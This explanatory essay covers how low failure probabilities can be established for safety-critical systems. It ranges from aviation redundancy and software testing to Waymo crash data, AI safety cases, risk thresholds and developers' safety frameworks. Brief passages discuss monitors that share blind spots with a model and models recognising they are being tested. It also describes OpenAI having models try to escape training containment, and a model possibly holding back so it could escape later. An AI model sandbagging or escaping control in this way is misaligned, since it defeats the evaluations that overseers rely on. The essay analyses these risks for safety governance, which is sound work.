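Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, any one of which is enough to steer it, and each fails with probability $q=10^{-4}$ in a given hour. If they fail independently, the probability of losing all three in the same hour is $q^3=10^{-12}$. But one event may disable all of them at once. If its probability is $c$ per hour, the total is roughly

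$$q^3+c.$$

With $c=10^{-8}$, the aircraft misses its target by a factor of ten, and a fourth hydraulic system exposed to the same event wouldn't help. In 1989 an engine part burst on a DC-10 over Iowa, and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. Engineers therefore devote much of their analysis to shared causes and try to keep redundant parts physically apart.

This works much less well for software, because copies of a program all fail on the same input instead of wearing out at different times. Using different programs helps less than one might hope. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they had failed independently.

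In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that redundancy doesn't spare developers the testing needed to establish very low failure rates. To claim a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ for a set of programs, developers must know how often the programs fail together, and measuring that takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole set. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded that if a tester with no prior knowledge has seen a program run for $t$ hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another $t$ hours without failing. A tester who wants to be confident about a billion hours after testing for a thousand must already have had very good reasons to trust the program.

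Aviation regulators assign software to levels according to how bad its failure would be, and require stricter development and checking at the higher levels, but they don't credit it with a numerical failure rate. A learned policy is harder to check than ordinary software because nobody wrote down how it is supposed to work inside, so reviewers can't compare its code with a design.

Developers of language models still hope that redundancy will help. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. Suppose a model attempts something catastrophic in one episode out of 10,000, and a monitor misses one dangerous attempt in 1,000. If the monitor's misses are independent of what the model is attempting, the combined failure rate is $10^{-7}$ per episode. If a tenth of the model's attempts are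 of a kind that the monitor can't recognise, the rate is $10^{-5}$, a hundred times higher. Shared weaknesses of this kind are a realistic worry, because the attacks that beat Redwood's final filter also worked nearly as well on its earlier versions. A red team has to attack all the layers together to find them.

### What driverless miles can now show

Self-driving cars are the learned policies with the best road record. Waymo's cars had roughly three serious crashes in 271.3 million driverless miles. The 95% interval for the expected number of crashes is 0.62 to 8.8, which corresponds to a rate of about $2\times10^{-9}$ to $3\times10^{-8}$ per mile. Even the top of this range is less than a sixth of the human rate in the same areas.

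On this measure the cars meet the standard of existing drivers. The same record can't show whether they meet the break-even rate of $10^{-8}$, which lies inside the interval. (The comparison is only rough, since the break-even rate concerns at-fault crashes of any severity, while the three crashes include any that other drivers caused.)

Even comparing a fleet with human drivers is still difficult if we count only deaths. At the average American rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths, so a fleet with one death over that distance could easily have been lucky. The RAND report's 275 million miles are enough for this comparison only if nobody dies.

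At an average of 25 miles per hour, the whole Waymo record is about 11 million hours of driving, spread over successive versions of the software. That is less than 0.4% of the 3 billion hours needed to support a claim of $10^{-9}$ per hour. Testers can show that a car meets the human standard because human drivers are fairly dangerous. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for most of the harms a language model might cause.

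### Probability limits for AI

Some researchers would borrow the safety case from other industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, quantify "acceptably" by requiring the developer to argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of deployment is below a threshold, "for example, 0.1%". By "catastrophe" they mean something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

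They also want lower thresholds for worse outcomes, as in aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization sorts risks by five levels of likelihood and five of severity. An accident that kills 50 people and one that ends human control over the future shouldn't have the same limit. Approving a 0.1% risk of catastrophe shouldn't become routine either, because if ten developers each received approval for five periods at that level, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 5%.

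To see what 0.1% asks of a red team, take a model that answers a billion queries a day and a deployment period of one year. If a single bad answer were enough for a catastrophe, the limit per query would be

$$\frac{0.001}{3.65\times10^{11}}\approx2.7\times10^{-15}.$$

Plain testing would require about 3,000 years' worth of traffic without a failure. Suppose instead that a red team makes a million attempts and none produces a catastrophe. For $p\le3a/N$ to give the same assurance, the ratio bound $a$ would have to be below about $10^{-9}$, so the red team would have to make every possible catastrophic answer at least a billion times as likely as real use does.

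But most dangerous answers don't lead to a catastrophe. If one in a million did, the acceptable rate of dangerous answers would be $2.7\times10^{-9}$ per query. The red team would then have to make each dangerous answer only about 1,100 times as likely, which seems much more achievable. So the required strength of the red team depends on how often dangerous answers lead to catastrophes. No red team can measure that, because it depends on what people do with the answers.

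Clymer and colleagues describe how developers could avoid estimating the failure rate by showing that the model can't cause a catastrophe even if it tries. The red team works out how someone might cause one with the model's help and designs harmless tasks that require similar skills. Developers then train the model on those tasks as well as they can. If it still fails at them, and preferably also at much easier versions, it is probably too weak to be dangerous. The red team must still be "sufficiently competitive" with real users at finding ways to cause a catastrophe, which is close to Christiano's standard of a red team better than nature. If the model fails even the easier versions, that leaves a margin for some strategies the red team missed.

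Clymer and colleagues expect this argument to stop working as models become more useful, since a model that could do half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous skills. Developers would then have to show that their safeguards hold, or that the model behaves well even when it could do harm. Clymer and colleagues note that the second claim is hard to support because evaluators may put less effort into finding jailbreaks than all users combined.

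A limit of 0.1% also applies to the argument itself. Suppose a safety case rests on ten claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is false is

$$1-0.99^{10}\approx9.6\%.$$

If a false claim led to a catastrophe once in 100 cases, that risk alone would use up nearly all of the 0.1%, however low the failure rate calculated inside the argument. It is hard to imagine being more than 99% sure that a red team is as good as everyone it stands in for.

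### Turning a risk limit into a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold that regulators and developers use for AI. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, such as the EU's $10^{25}$ operations. Training computation is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of risk, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, and a risk threshold states how likely a harm of a given size is allowed to be.

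They recommend setting risk thresholds first and using them to choose capability thresholds, on which developers would mainly rely in practice. The steps are as follows:

1. Decide how much risk of a particular harm is acceptable.
2. Map the ways in which a model could contribute to that harm.
3. Estimate the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless developers added safeguards.

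Suppose a society accepts an additional risk of 0.1% a year that somebody uses a model to cause a major blackout, and 20 groups attempt such an attack every year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most

$$\frac{0.001}{20}=0.00005,$$

or 0.005 percentage points. No experiment with a few hundred participants could measure such a small effect. If there were 200 groups instead of 20, the limit would be ten times lower, and nobody knows the number of groups very well either. Experts would have to judge which test results correspond to the limit, and they might disagree widely.

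The calculation still has some use because it makes the experts state how many attackers they expect, and others can challenge that number. Koessler and colleagues observe that developers who set capability thresholds have mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that harm is. This can make thresholds stricter than necessary, for example when few people want to carry out the attack.

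### What rules and developers' frameworks require

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable. They left open whether to define these by capability, by estimated risk or in some other way. Most chose capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and finds capability thresholds in nine of them. Two others, xAI and Magic, put more emphasis on numerical benchmark scores, which don't give the probability of a catastrophe.

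The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. It sets no maximum probability, but requires developers who sign it to define measurable tiers of risk and explain which tiers they consider acceptable. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. They must also leave a safety margin.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets no numerical limit on the likelihood of such harm, requiring only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, as the company's models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds.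 OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces the risks covered by EU and Californian law.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea of a safety case to training, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power is difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

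The guidelines do call for some numerical limits. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and stop if this exceeds a set level, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that the guidelines also set deadlines for responding to urgent alerts, after which training pauses automatically. Both kinds of limit are easy to check, but neither article reports a maximum probability of catastrophe.

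People make the final decision. A colleague who didn't write the safety case writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk independently. The training team has to respond, and then several senior leaders review the case, any of whom can stop the run. Clymer and colleagues had recommended something similar, a "risk case" written by outside experts that regulators would read alongside the developer's safety case. They drew on the inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry had proposed risk cases so that reviewers would concentrate on what could go wrong. OpenAI's dissenter works for the company and so is less independent than the outside experts Clymer and colleagues recommended.

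By November 2026, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring models to pass a safety review before each new stage of testing and use. At each stage, the company judges whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", which is again a category rather than a probability.

Part of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has groups of its strongest models try to escape from the isolated environments where it trains its models. In ordinary red-teaming, developers have to guess how skilled real attackers will be. Here the feared attacker is the model itself, so the red team's abilities roughly match the attacker's, as long as the models try as hard as they would in a real escape. But a model might hold back so that it could escape later, and a team of current models may be too weak to test the containment of the next model.

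In December 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to cross a limit. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Perplexity is a measure of capability, and the proposal includes no corresponding number for risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

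### Numerical limits when the estimates are weak

A developer who releases a model accepts some probability of catastrophe, whether or not anyone writes it down. Koessler and colleagues argue that writing down a limit in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the tests found is acceptable. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets developers compare a risk from hacking with a risk from loss of control and focus their effort where it prevents the most harm. A risk limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, so it needn't change when better ones appear.

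A main argument against numerical risk limits is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. If experts' estimates of a risk range from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-3}$, whether a developer meets a limit of $10^{-5}$ depends on which expert it chooses. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objects that the quantitative thresholds in developers' frameworks lack a rigorous justification. She adds that the limits of red-teaming undermine the safety assessments on which these frameworks rely.

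Numerical limits can also make the estimates worse, because they give developers a reason to produce low ones. A developer who has to show an attack success rate below 1% can easily do so without misreporting anything, by hiring less experienced attackers, giving them less time or allowing each of them a single attempt. A limit on the success rate therefore has to specify the adversary too, and ideally someone other than the developer would choose that adversary.

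People also disagree about what a limit should balance. A general-purpose model may help with both medical research and cyberattacks, and the same restriction can reduce both. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make that choice, but want companies to start experimenting now. Until risk estimates improve, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

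That seems right for a limit such as 0.1% a year, which no current test can confirm. But reviewers can still use a number to identify a bad argument. If a developer's safety case depends on a red team making every failure a billion times as likely as it is in real use, reviewers can see that the case doesn't work, even if nobody knows the true risk.

For day-to-day decisions, it is more useful to have rules that an inspector can check, such as a requirement to train without live internet access. Clymer and colleagues recommend deriving such rules from safety cases where possible and making the connection explicit. Aviation regulators rely on such rules for software, but they have had decades of accident records to help them check whether their procedures work. Developers of frontier models replace their systems every few months, and they must prevent the worst outcomes without a single such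 accident to learn from.
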